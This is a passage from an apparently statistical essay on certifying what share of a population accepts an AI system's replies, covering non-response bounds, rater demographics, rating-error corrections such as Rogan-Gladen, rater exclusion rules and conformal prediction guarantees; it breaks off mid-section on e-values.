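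Outside information can also narrow the range. Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, find the lowest and highest results consistent with known facts about the population, such as its average age or the survey's response rate. They needed only a few such facts to obtain informative bounds on how education affects income in UK Biobank, a health study whose volunteers are far from a random sample. For acceptance, the most useful facts would be about things that predict rejection, such as how people voted in a referendum on vouchers.

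### A limit on under-representation

The assumption can also be stated as a limit on how under-represented anyone can be. Suppose 40 percent of the people invited respond, but only 16 percent of those who would reject the AI's reply respond. Rejecters are then under-represented by a factor of 40/16 = 2.5, so the rejection rate in the population is 2.5 times the rate among respondents. If 4 percent of respondents reject the reply, 10 percent of the population would, and the acceptance share is exactly 90 percent.

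In general, if nobody is under-represented by more than a factor Γ (the Greek capital gamma),

rejection in the target population ≤ Γ × rejection in the sampled population.

The sampled population is everyone who could have become a rater, weighted by their chance of taking part. The developer sees only some of them, so the 4 percent has to be an upper confidence bound on the share who reject, not the rejection rate in the sample. With Γ = 2.5, the developer must show with 95 percent confidence that at least 96 percent of the sampled population accepts, which takes 74 unanimous raters instead of 29.

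A slightly different assumption gives a slightly better bound. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) builds on a method by Aronow and Lee that limits the ratio between any two people's chances of taking part. If this ratio is at most 2.5 and 4 of every 100 respondents reject, then in the worst case each rejecter represents 2.5 times as many people as each accepter. At most 10/(10 + 96), or 9.4 percent, of the population then rejects.

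Researchers can't determine the right value of Γ from the data. Miratrix and colleagues assumed a ratio of at most 9 when they estimated how Aymara students, an Indigenous minority in northern Chile, would have scored if all of them had taken a national mathematics test. The 847 who took it averaged 502 points, and the researchers estimated that the average for all Aymara students would have been between 410 and 591. A developer that assumed Γ = 9 would need 269 unanimous raters to certify the voucher reply. Miratrix and colleagues narrowed their range by assuming that the scores were distributed symmetrically, but they note that such assumptions are rarely available when the only outcomes are yes and no.

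Known imbalances give a minimum for Γ. In the education example, people without a degree were 60 percent of the population and 20 percent of the raters, so without weighting Γ must be at least 3. No finite Γ covers people who could not have taken part, such as those without internet access in an online study. The developer can instead count all of them as rejecters. If they are 3 percent of adults and rejection among the rest could be as high as 10 percent, total rejection could reach 3 + 0.97 × 10, or 12.7 percent, and the 90 percent claim fails.

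### Does the mix of raters change the verdict?

An unrepresentative sample produces a wrong answer only if the missing people judge differently. Aroyo and colleagues designed DICES to study such differences. It has two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The first set has 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from a pool of 173 raters in India and the United States. The second has 350 conversations, all rated by each of 123 Americans. For this set, Aroyo and colleagues aimed to recruit equal numbers from 12 groups, formed by combining three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories.

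After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, 104 remained in the second set. Twenty-five were white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial, and almost half were in the youngest age group. White raters made up about a quarter of the pool, far below their share of the US population. A pool like this is good for comparing groups, but the overall share of its raters who call a conversation safe isn't an estimate of the share of Americans who would.

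Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended the approach to images with the DIVE dataset. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and collected harm ratings for 1,000 AI-generated images. The average differences between groups were small. A Black rater gave a higher harm score than a white rater with probability 0.57, and a woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

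Groups that differ little on average can reach opposite verdicts on particular outputs. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety reviews by repeatedly drawing five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else. Of 450 images that might show bias, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged between 24 and 28, or about 6 percent, that the other raters passed. The researchers had chosen the images partly because earlier reviewers disagreed about them, so the figure for ordinary outputs is probably lower.

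Which differences between groups matter also depends on what raters are asked. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot replies on gender-related topics. Men rated the replies 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did. Helpfulness ratings differed significantly by age, but not by gender, politics or ethnicity. A developer asking whether replies are helpful should therefore pay most attention to the age mix of its raters, at least for replies like these.

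Ali and colleagues also found that models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Sana and colleagues trained one model on preferences from all 1,394 people in their rater pool and another on preferences from their panel of 145. They had GPT-5.2 compare the models' answers against the 75 principles that Anthropic had compiled from public votes, and the panel's model won 62 percent of the comparisons. Weighting all 1,394 people by the same quotas helped much less, with a win rate of 52 percent. These results support paying attention to who the raters are, but they come from an AI judge and don't show how many Americans would accept either model's answers.

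Other studies find weaker effects. The 550 raters in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), most of them in the United States or the United Kingdom, chose between two actions in everyday scenarios. Different demographic groups chose the action that displayed a given trait at similar rates. But these rates are averages over many scenarios, so groups could still disagree about individual ones.

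In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Education, gender, politics and other personal traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27 percent. A panel that matches the population on age, gender and education could therefore still contain too few of the people who would reject an output. Random selection protects against this better because it tends to balance unmeasured traits too.

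### Describing the population in a certificate

An auditor who sees only "90 percent of adults" can't tell which of these problems a study has, so the developer should publish enough detail for the auditor to redo the calculation. The entry for the voucher reply might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population, place and date | Everyone aged 18 or over living in the country on 1 October 2026 |
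| Reason for this target | The reply concerns a public policy that affects non-users too |
| Sampling frame and who is missing | The population register, which omits about 1 percent of adults |
| Recruitment | 1,000 people drawn at random from the register |
| Answers | 400 people answered, and 393 of them accepted |
| Raters removed | None |
| Weights and effective sample size | No weights, so the effective sample size is 400 |
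| Assumption about non-response | People who would reject are under-represented by at most a factor of 2.5 |

With 7 rejections among 400 people, the exact upper bound on the rejection rate is 3.3 percent. Multiplying this bound by 2.5 gives about 8 percent, and counting everyone missing from the register as a rejecter brings the total to about 9 percent. The 90 percent claim therefore holds under the stated assumption, and would still hold with a factor of up to about 2.8.

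The developer should also publish the result without the assumption. If everyone who didn't answer or wasn't on the register is counted as a rejecter, the study supports an acceptance share of only about 36 percent. The certificate should include the date because opinions change. The Swiss researchers surveyed the public before and after the boom in generative AI and found lower acceptance of AI the second time.

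## Telling disagreement apart from rating error

The certificate for the voucher reply is based on 393 recorded acceptances and 7 recorded rejections. The calculation treats each recorded answer as the rater's real opinion, but raters skim, click the wrong button and change their minds. Rating error is the difference between a recorded judgement and the judgement the rater would consistently hold.

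Rating error can easily distort a claim that 90 percent of people accept a reply, because the claim leaves room for only 10 percent to reject it and error rates can be that high. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated how often people's labels differ from the label they would give most often if they judged the same item repeatedly. The average was 12 percent for judgements of whether online comments are toxic, and 5 percent for ratings of adult content on web pages. If everybody accepts a reply but a tenth of them click "reject" by mistake, the recorded acceptance rate is only 90 percent.

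### Why a rater might reject the voucher reply

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Stable dissent | The rater has read the reply, thinks it gives bad arguments too much room, and would reject it again next week |
| Momentary variation | The rater is undecided and rejects the reply today, but would accept it on most other days |
| Misreading | The rater misses the paragraph against vouchers and thinks the reply is one-sided |
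| Careless answering | The rater clicks without reading in order to finish sooner |
| A different understanding of the question | The rater takes "acceptable" to mean "what I would have written myself" |

All of these except stable dissent can also produce a mistaken acceptance. The cause affecting a rater's answers may change during a long session. Jinadu and Ding (2023) point out in *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* that a single annotator can supply thousands of labels over several days, so both fatigue and changing opinions can affect the data.

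Disagreement is hardest to tell apart from error when a rater understands the question differently. The rater may answer carefully and consistently, but answer a question the developer didn't mean to ask. Detailed instructions reduce such differences, but they can also change what the study measures. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), groups of 20 annotators judged the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The group with guidelines agreed significantly more, because its annotators applied the guidelines instead of their own views. The developer should therefore make the question clear without telling raters how to judge.

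The user's question can be ambiguous too. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but some people think of 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A rater who rejects "1957" for that reason hasn't made a careless mistake.

Agreement between raters also does not prove that they judged correctly. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn that annotators can agree while all misinterpreting a concept in the same way. For example, if a survey page cuts off the last paragraph of the voucher reply, all 29 raters could accept a shortened version that users never see.

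### How errors change the acceptance rate

Let *p* be the true acceptance share and *q* the share of recorded acceptances in an unlimited sample. Let *a* be the rate of mistaken rejections among people who really accept the reply, and *b* the rate of mistaken acceptances among people who really reject it. Then

*q* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If 5 percent of accepters and 5 percent of dissenters answer wrongly, a true acceptance share of 94.4 percent gives a recorded share of 0.944 × 0.95 + 0.056 × 0.05, or 90 percent. The first term counts accepters who answer correctly, and the second counts dissenters who answer wrongly. If instead accepters make no mistakes but half of dissenters click "accept" from habit, a true share of 80 percent also gives a recorded share of 90 percent, because 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

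Rating errors can make a good reply fail the 29-rater test or a bad reply pass it. If everyone accepts a reply but 5 percent click "reject" by mistake, it passes only 23 percent of the time. If just below 90 percent of people accept a reply but half of the dissenters click "accept" by mistake, the recorded share rises to just below 95 percent, and the reply's chance of passing rises from under 5 percent to about 23 percent.

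When *p* is 90 percent, there are nine accepters for every dissenter, so mistaken acceptances raise the recorded share above the true one only if *b* is more than nine times *a*. Random slips that affect everyone equally therefore lower the recorded share and make the test too strict. An auditor who wants to prevent false certificates should worry more about habits that lead dissenters to record acceptance, such as politeness or a tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes.

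### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when a medical test misses some infections and gives some false alarms. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive by rearranging the error model. For acceptance, multiplying out the brackets gives

*q* = *b* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*).

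Subtracting *b* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *a* − *b* gives

*p* = (*q* − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*).

With *q* = 0.9 and both error rates at 0.05, the formula gives 0.85/0.9, or 94.4 percent. If *a* + *b* = 1, the formula divides by zero. Accepters and dissenters are then equally likely to click "accept", so the answers contain no information about *p*.

The corrected estimate is less precise than the recorded share. Dividing by 1 − *a* − *b*, which is below 1, magnifies the sampling error. The developer usually has to estimate the error rates as well, from a validation study of people whose real opinions it has established some other way. With *n* raters in the main study, and *m* accepters and *r* dissenters in the validation study, the variance of the estimate is approximately

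[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *a*(1 − *a*)*p*²/*m* + *b*(1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)²/*r*] / (1 − *a* − *b*)².

Suppose 900 of 1,000 raters accept the voucher reply. The lower bounds below have approximately 95 percent confidence.

| Treatment of error | Estimated share | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 88.4% |
| Both rates known to be 5% | 94.4% | 1.1 points | 92.7% |
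| Both rates estimated at 5% from 180 accepters and 20 dissenters | 94.4% | 2.0 points | 91.1% |

Estimating the error rates nearly doubles the standard error. Almost all of the increase comes from *a*, because most people are accepters and a small change in their error rate affects many answers. The standard error can even exceed the estimate itself, as in a medical example from Edwards and colleagues. In a study of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3 percent) were positive. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error was this large mainly because the false-alarm rate came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive.

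The approximation behind these intervals is also weakest where developers most need it, when the true share is close to 0 or 100 percent. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) notes that standard intervals have limitations near those extremes, although the correction itself works for any yes-or-no measure with validation data. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly, and several alternatives treat the error rates as known.

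A more basic obstacle is that no laboratory test shows whether someone really accepts a reply. The closest substitute may be an interview in which a researcher goes through the reply with the rater and asks again whether they accept it. Error rates estimated from these interviews apply to the main study only if its raters make mistakes at the same rates as the people interviewed.

A developer can avoid estimating *a* by assuming that every recorded rejection is real. The true rejection rate is then the recorded rate divided by 1 − *b*, and any mistaken rejections would make the true rate lower. The developer needs 36 unanimous raters instead of 29 if *b* is at most 20 percent, and 59 if *b* could be as high as 50 percent. Because the voucher certificate already allows for dissenters being less likely to respond, it would fail if one dissenter in five had clicked "accept" by mistake, though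 it would still hold if one in ten had.

### What repeat ratings reveal

If each person rates the reply once, the developer learns only *q*, which isn't enough to determine *p*, *a* and *b*. Asking the same people again after a delay provides more information. In every row of the table below, the recorded acceptance share is 90 percent.

| What is really happening | True share | Accept twice | Answer differently | Reject twice |
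|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes mistakes | 90% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Everyone accepts, but each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong | 100% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong | 94.4% | 85.25% | 9.5% | 5.25% |
| Dissenters choose at random each time | 80% | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Half of dissenters always click "accept" | 80% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Two ratings per person are enough to easily distinguish error-free dissent from a reply that everyone accepts. But they barely distinguish a case where 94.4 percent of people truly accept the reply from one where 80 percent do and the rest choose at random. A third rating would help. In the first case, with a 5 percent chance of error per answer, 1.4 percent of people would reject the reply exactly two times out of three. In the second, 7.5 percent would.

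Repeating the question, however many times, cannot detect people who make the same mistake every time. If half of dissenters always click "accept", their answers look exactly like sincere acceptance. The same is true of anyone who misreads the reply the same way each time.

Repeat ratings still work well for questions of opinion. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) explains that people may disagree about a subjective question, such as the best flavour of ice cream, but each person's own answers should stay consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. No score changed by more than one point. That is good consistency for an average score, but when ratings are used to measure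 acceptance, a change from 4 to 3 can turn an accepter into a rejecter.

Raters can be much less consistent on contested items. When two annotators for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) scored some texts a second time, they changed their scores most for texts on which they had first disagreed. Their second scores agreed more with each other than with their own first scores. This suggests that they had come to understand the task similarly, so the changes were probably not just random slips.

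### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon and colleagues turned repeat ratings into a correction method. They wanted to measure how well automatic classifiers match people's opinions, and they treated each annotator's most frequent answer, called the primary label, as that person's real opinion. For a yes-or-no question, the method starts with *r*, the fraction of repeated pairs in which a person gives two different answers. If each answer independently differs from the primary label with probability *f*, a pair differs when exactly one of its answers is wrong, so

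*r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), and therefore *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*))/2.

The corrected share is then (*q* − *f*)/(1 − 2*f*), which is the Rogan-Gladen formula with *a* and *b* both equal to *f*. Few datasets contain many repeats of one item, so Gordon and colleagues pooled items with similar levels of disagreement. Among comments labeled for toxicity where 55 to 60 percent of labels agreed with the majority, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, which makes *f* about 17.6 percent. If 60 percent of annotators call such a comment toxic, the corrected share is 65 percent.

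The test of the method used 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, and treated the annotator's most common answer as their real opinion. The estimated error rate was 11.2 percent, close to the observed 10.1 percent. Correcting a dataset with one label per annotator moved accuracy only 27 percent of the way to its value under the annotators' most common answers.

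For a 90 percent claim, it is risky to assume that accepters and dissenters make equally many mistakes. In the table above, when dissenters choose at random, people contradict themselves 10 percent of the time. The deconvolution then gives an error rate *f* of 5.3 percent and a corrected share of 94.7 percent, although the true share is 80 percent. The method can also miss a small minority. If 8 percent of people reject a reply and the estimated error rate is 10 percent, the formula gives a negative number of dissenters, which the method replaces with zero.

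For datasets without repeats, Gordon and colleagues estimate *f* by predicting each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators and counting the wrong predictions. For the adult content ratings, this method gave an error rate of 22.6 percent, compared with 5.4 percent from repeats. They acknowledge that it suits group differences better than individual ones. A person with an unusual but firm opinion can therefore look inconsistent, which makes the method a poor basis for a certificate.

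The developer also has to decide whether momentary variation is an error. Someone who would accept the reply on six days out of ten counts as an accepter under the primary-label definition, which is reasonable for a claim about settled opinions. If the claim is about people's first reactions to the reply, the four days of rejection matter, and the developer shouldn't correct for them.

### Check questions and written reasons

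A check question is one that any attentive rater should get right. For example, the developer could include a chatbot reply that answers a different question, and see who accepts it. Unlike repeat ratings, this can catch raters who always click "accept". The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* similarly had to recognise some pairs of responses as identical. But raters who pass these easy checks may still misread a long reply about school vouchers.

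Written reasons can show that a rater misread a reply. If a rater writes that the voucher reply "never mentions the arguments against", the developer knows that the rater missed a paragraph. The developer should check the reasons for acceptance just as closely, because correcting only mistaken rejections would raise the acceptance rate. Ideally, whoever reviews the reasons shouldn't know which verdict each one accompanied, though the wording will often reveal it.

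Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI replies to 107 prompts and briefly explain each verdict. For each prompt, three participants marked three replies as acceptable or not. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. They conclude that methods that keep only the most popular reply discard others that people also find acceptable.

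The counts alone are weak evidence for this conclusion. Participants accepted 65 percent of the replies they saw. If each verdict had been random and independent, with a 65 percent chance of acceptance, about 80 percent of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The reasons participants gave are better evidence, because random clicking doesn't produce specific explanations. For example, one group's second choice, a reply about a village proverb, won support because it interpreted the proverb as a gentle invitation and not a personal insult.

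### Models that assume a true answer

Latent-class models estimate hidden categories from observed answers. The Dawid-Skene model (1979), the best known for human ratings, assumes that every item has one true label. It starts from a guess, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater reports each label for each true label. It then recalculates the probable labels, giving more weight to reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. A later model, MACE, assumes that a rater either gives the true label or "spams", choosing a label without regard to the item. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes another extension, GLAD, which allows some items to be harder than others.

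These models work well for questions such as whether a photograph contains a cat. They are unsuitable for measuring acceptance, because they estimate whether a reply is truly acceptable rather than how many people accept it. Suppose every rater reports the true label 80 percent of the time, and "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are equally likely beforehand. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the reply is truly acceptable by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each rejection divides them by 4. If seven of ten raters accept, the odds are 4⁴, or 256 to 1. The model then gives a 99.6 percent probability that the reply is acceptable, although three of the ten raters rejected it.

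Dawid-Skene usually ends by choosing the most probable label for each item. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the label probabilities and averages them into a score for each AI system. The aim is a ranking of systems that stays the same when some raters drop out. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons where raters were unanimous on only 17 percent of responses, STABLEVAL's rankings were more stable than those from majority votes or Dawid-Skene. On a dataset with high agreement, all three methods gave the same ranking. But an average probability of correctness, however stable, is not an acceptance share. Bonagiri and colleagues also warn that such models could obscure genuine minority views if misapplied.

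In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80 percent from a majority group and 20 percent from a minority. As the two groups disagreed on more items, older models became worse at recovering the minority's opinions because they treated disagreement with the consensus as error. The NUTMEG model instead allows each group its own true label. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated with the real values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

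The improvement depends on knowing which groups of raters answer differently. NUTMEG assumes that everyone in a group would give the same answer when they make an effort, so a lone dissenter within a group still looks unreliable. Personal traits such as education and politics explained very little of the variation in the PluriHarms ratings, so grouping raters by those traits could still leave most dissent looking like error.

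### Excluding raters

In many studies, researchers remove raters who seem careless. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 DICES raters for reasons that included finishing suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. They applied these criteria only after all the ratings were in. The 19 were 15 percent of the raters, more than the 10 percent who may dissent under a claim that 90 percent of people accept a system's outputs.

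Suppose all 104 remaining raters accepted an output and the other 19 all sincerely rejected it. Then only 84.6 percent of the 123 people recruited would accept it. If the 123 were a random sample of the target population, the 104 unanimous answers alone would seem to support a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that at least 97 percent of the population accepts the output. Counting the other 19 as rejections lowers that figure to about 78 percent.

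It is reasonable to exclude careless raters, because a random click isn't anyone's opinion and including it doesn't make the study more representative. If 15 percent of raters click accept or reject at random, the recorded acceptance rate would be only 84 percent for a reply that 90 percent of people accept, and 92.5 percent for one that everyone accepts. Without exclusions, good replies would often fail.

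Signs of carelessness can also be signs of disagreement. Someone who thinks chatbots should never discuss politics may quickly and sincerely reject every political reply. Jinadu and Ding describe a similar problem with automatic filters, which flag labels that a neural network predicts poorly. For subjective questions, those labels often reflect minority opinions.

A developer can also use exclusions to make a failed study pass. Suppose 12 of 110 raters reject a reply, so 89 percent accept it. If the developer excludes seven of the rejecters for answering too quickly, five rejections remain among 103 raters, which is few enough to pass. The developer has removed only 6 percent of the raters, less than half the proportion removed from DICES.

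To prevent this, the developer should fix the exclusion rules before collecting any answers. A rule may use a person's reading time, answers to check questions or consistency on other items, but not their verdict on the output the developer wants to certify or their agreement with the majority. Someone who can't see those verdicts should apply the rules. The developer should also pilot them, because a time limit that suits fast readers could exclude many older people or people reading in a second language. If the pilot shows that many people misunderstand the question, the developer should rewrite it rather than exclude them.

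As with people who don't answer, the safest rule is to count every excluded rater as a rejection. With 123 raters, the exact test allows six rejections, so a claim can pass under this rule only if exclusions are rare. A developer who finds the rule too strict can publish the result both with and without exclusions, along with the share of excluded raters who would have to accept for the claim to hold. In the DICES example, at least 7 of the 19 excluded raters would have to accept for the share among all 123 recruits to reach 90 percent. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) takes a similar approach to claims about emotion classifiers, giving a single figure only if it holds under the least favourable treatment of rating error and otherwise reporting a range.

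## Conformal guarantees for raters and outputs

The exact test used so far limits how often a developer certifies a false claim about a population. Machine learning researchers often use conformal prediction, which instead gives a guarantee about the next case. From a few people's scores for the voucher reply, it calculates a score that the next person will probably meet or exceed. This guarantee needs far fewer raters than a certificate and is easy to mistake for one.

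### Nine raters and a tenth

Suppose nine randomly chosen adults score the voucher reply from 0 to 100, and the lowest score is 62. The developer then draws a tenth adult at random. Before anyone answers, nothing distinguishes the tenth person from the other nine, so all ten are equally likely to give the lowest score. The chance that the tenth person scores the reply lower than everyone else is therefore 1 in 10, or less if ties are possible. With *n* raters, the next person's score is at least the lowest of theirs with probability at least

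*n*/(*n* + 1).

This argument requires the ten scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that exchangeable observations need not be independent. If a developer draws ten of a firm's 100 employees without replacement, each answer slightly changes what to expect from the others, but every order is still equally likely. Like Wilks's limits, the argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

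### 90 percent on average, but only 61 percent of the time

The floor is the lowest of the nine scores. The 90 percent guarantee is marginal, meaning that it is an average over all the panels the developer might have drawn. For any one panel, the share of adults whose scores would be at or above the floor could be well above or below 90 percent.

The floor is low enough for that share to be at least 90 percent if at least one of the nine raters belongs to the least satisfied tenth of the population, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 percent. In the other 39 percent of panels, the floor is too high for 90 percent of adults to reach. In one-twentieth of all panels, fewer than 72 percent would reach it.

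A developer who wants to be 95 percent confident about the panel it drew needs a sample-conditional guarantee. That guarantee requires 29 raters, as the zero-rejection rule does, because 1 − 0.9²⁹ is 95.3 percent.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if there are no ties and the floor is the *k*th-lowest of *n* scores, the share follows a beta distribution with parameters *n* + 1 − *k* and *k*.

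| Raters | Floor | Average share who reach it | Chance that the share is at least 90% | Share that 95% of panels exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Lowest score | 90% | 61% | 72% |
| 99 | 10th-lowest | 90% | 54% | 85% |
| 999 | 100th-lowest | 90% | 51% | 88% |
| 29 | Lowest score | 96.7% | 95% | 90% |

If the developer chooses a floor that gives a 90 percent share on average, adding raters brings the share closer to 90 percent, but it still falls short nearly half the time. To be confident of at least 90 percent, the developer has to choose a floor that gives a higher average share, such as the lowest of 29 scores.

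Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that the sample-conditional guarantee requires independent observations, while the marginal guarantee needs only exchangeable ones. Suppose a developer tosses a coin to choose between two survey agencies and recruits everyone from the chosen one. The scores are exchangeable, so the next person from the same agency still reaches the floor with probability at least 29/30. But if all of one agency's members accept the reply and all of the other's reject it, the developer gets 29 acceptances half the time, even though only half of the two agencies' combined members accept it.

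### Why nine acceptances do not certify the reply

Suppose the developer fixed the acceptance line at 60 in advance, and all nine raters scored the reply 62 or higher. Before the developer knows the panel's lowest score, the next person has a 90 percent chance of matching or exceeding it. That figure averages over panels whose lowest score is low, and so easy to reach, and panels whose lowest score is high, and so harder to reach. It no longer applies once the developer singles out panels whose lowest score is above 60, so the developer can't conclude that the next person has a 90 percent chance of scoring the reply at least 62, or that at least 90 percent of people accept it.

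If 80 percent of people give the reply a score of 80 and the rest give it 20, all nine raters give it 80 in 13 percent of panels, and the next person has only an 80 percent chance of matching them. In the other 87 percent of panels, the floor (the lowest of the nine scores) is 20, which everybody reaches. Overall, the next person reaches the floor 97 percent of the time, so the conformal guarantee holds easily. But if the developer certifies 90 percent acceptance whenever all nine raters accept the reply by scoring it 80, it issues certificates only in the 13 percent of panels with the high floor, and all of them are false because only 80 percent of people accept the reply.

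If nine randomly chosen raters all accept a reply under a fixed acceptance line, this supports, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that at least 72 percent of people would accept it. Whatever the true share, the chance that nine random people accept the reply and a tenth rejects it is at most 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 3.9 percent. That figure is low partly because a poor reply seldom gets nine acceptances, so it is not the chance that a tenth person rejects a reply that nine have already accepted.

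### Predicting reactions to the next output

Conformal prediction can also cover outputs that nobody has rated yet, if the developer has a model that predicts ratings. In split conformal prediction, the developer trains the model on some rated outputs and keeps others for calibration. Suppose it shows each of 99 calibration outputs to one random person. The shortfall for each output is the predicted score minus the actual score, so it is positive when the person liked the output less than predicted. The developer sorts the shortfalls and takes the 90th-smallest as its cut-off.

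If the cut-off is 20 and the model predicts a score of 85 for a new output, that output's floor is 65. The new shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it is within the cut-off with probability at least 90 percent. A random person therefore scores a random new output at or above its floor at least 90 percent of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, but the shortfalls are then larger and the floors lower.

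This guarantee is about a random output and a random rater together, so it can hide contested outputs, as an average acceptance rate can. As a remedy, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe fixing the topics in advance and calculating a separate cut-off for each. A 90 percent guarantee requires at least nine calibration outputs per topic. Without further assumptions, no useful guarantee of this kind can extend to every individual output. If the developer releases only the outputs whose floors reach the acceptance line, it cannot quote the same 90 percent for them, because the guarantee does not account for that selection.

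The developer would rather know the next output's acceptance share. If it knew the shares of 39 random outputs, the next output's share would be at least the lowest of them with probability 39/40. But nobody observes an acceptance share directly. The developer can instead calculate an exact lower bound for each of the 39 outputs, with 97.5 percent confidence, and use the lowest of the bounds as its floor. This floor can be too high for only two reasons:

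- The next output has a lower share than all 39. The chance of this is at most 1 in 40.
- The bound for the least accepted of the 39 is above its true share. The chance of this is also at most 1 in 40.

The share of people who accept the next output therefore reaches the floor with probability at least 95 percent. With 36 raters per output and no rejections, the floor is 90 percent, which requires 1,404 ratings in total. A single rejection lowers the floor to 85 percent. As with the nine raters, the 95 percent is an average over all the studies the developer might have run, so the developer can't certify a two-level claim from one study that happens to produce a floor of 90 percent.

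### When several people rate each output

Many datasets have several ratings per output, which researchers commonly reduce to a majority vote before calibrating. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured the effect on a model that lists possible diagnoses for photographs of a skin problem, drawn from 419 conditions. Dermatologists had often disagreed about the photographs. When the researchers calibrated the lists on the top-voted diagnosis, aiming for 73 percent coverage, the lists covered only 62 percent of the dermatologists' opinion on average. Some lists omitted diagnoses that several dermatologists considered plausible, including melanoma. To reach the target, the researchers had to lengthen the average list from 2.7 conditions to 4.6. A developer who calibrates on each panel's median score makes the same mistake, because the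 resulting lower bound applies to the typical rater, and a random rater may be much less satisfied.

Treating every rating as a separate data point also overstates how many outputs were tested. Ten ratings for each of 99 outputs make 990 data points but cover only 99 outputs. In the extreme case, the developer has 99 ratings of a single, very popular output. They produce a high floor, but it can't be used to predict ratings of the next output. The usual exchangeability argument fails because the new rating belongs to a different output, so swapping it with one of the 99 would change the joint distribution.

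Stutz and colleagues number each output's ratings from 1 to 10. The 99 ratings numbered 1 are exchangeable with the new person's rating, as are the 99 numbered 2, and so on. For each number, they calculate a p-value, the fraction of the 100 ratings (including the new one) that are at least as bad as the new one. They average the ten p-values and rule out any score for which the average is at or below a chosen error rate α. Keeping one random rating per output and discarding the rest would also restore exchangeability, but the result would depend heavily on which ratings were kept.

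A single p-value is at or below α with probability at most α, but the average of several can be at or below α with probability as high as 2α. Suppose that whenever one p-value is below 10 percent, a second equals 10 percent minus the first, and that otherwise the two are equal. Each is at or below 5 percent only 5 percent of the time, but their average is exactly 5 percent whenever the first is below 10 percent, which happens 10 percent of the time. Stutz and colleagues therefore prove only that the new rating is not among the excluded scores with probability at least 1 − 2α. To guarantee a probability of 90 percent, a developer has to set α to 5 percent.

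They also give a version with a guarantee of (1 − α)(1 − δ), where δ can be very small. It uses a second set of independently drawn outputs to estimate the distribution of the averaged p-values, and adds a margin for the error in that estimate. With 500 outputs in the second set and δ at 1 percent, the margin is about 7 percentage points, which uses up most of a 10 percent error allowance.

### Averaging e-values instead

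Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, avoid the factor of two by comparing sizes instead of ranks. Let a person's dissatisfaction be 100 minus their score. For one rating per output, the e-value is

*E* = new person's dissatisfaction / average dissatisfaction of all *n* + 1 people.

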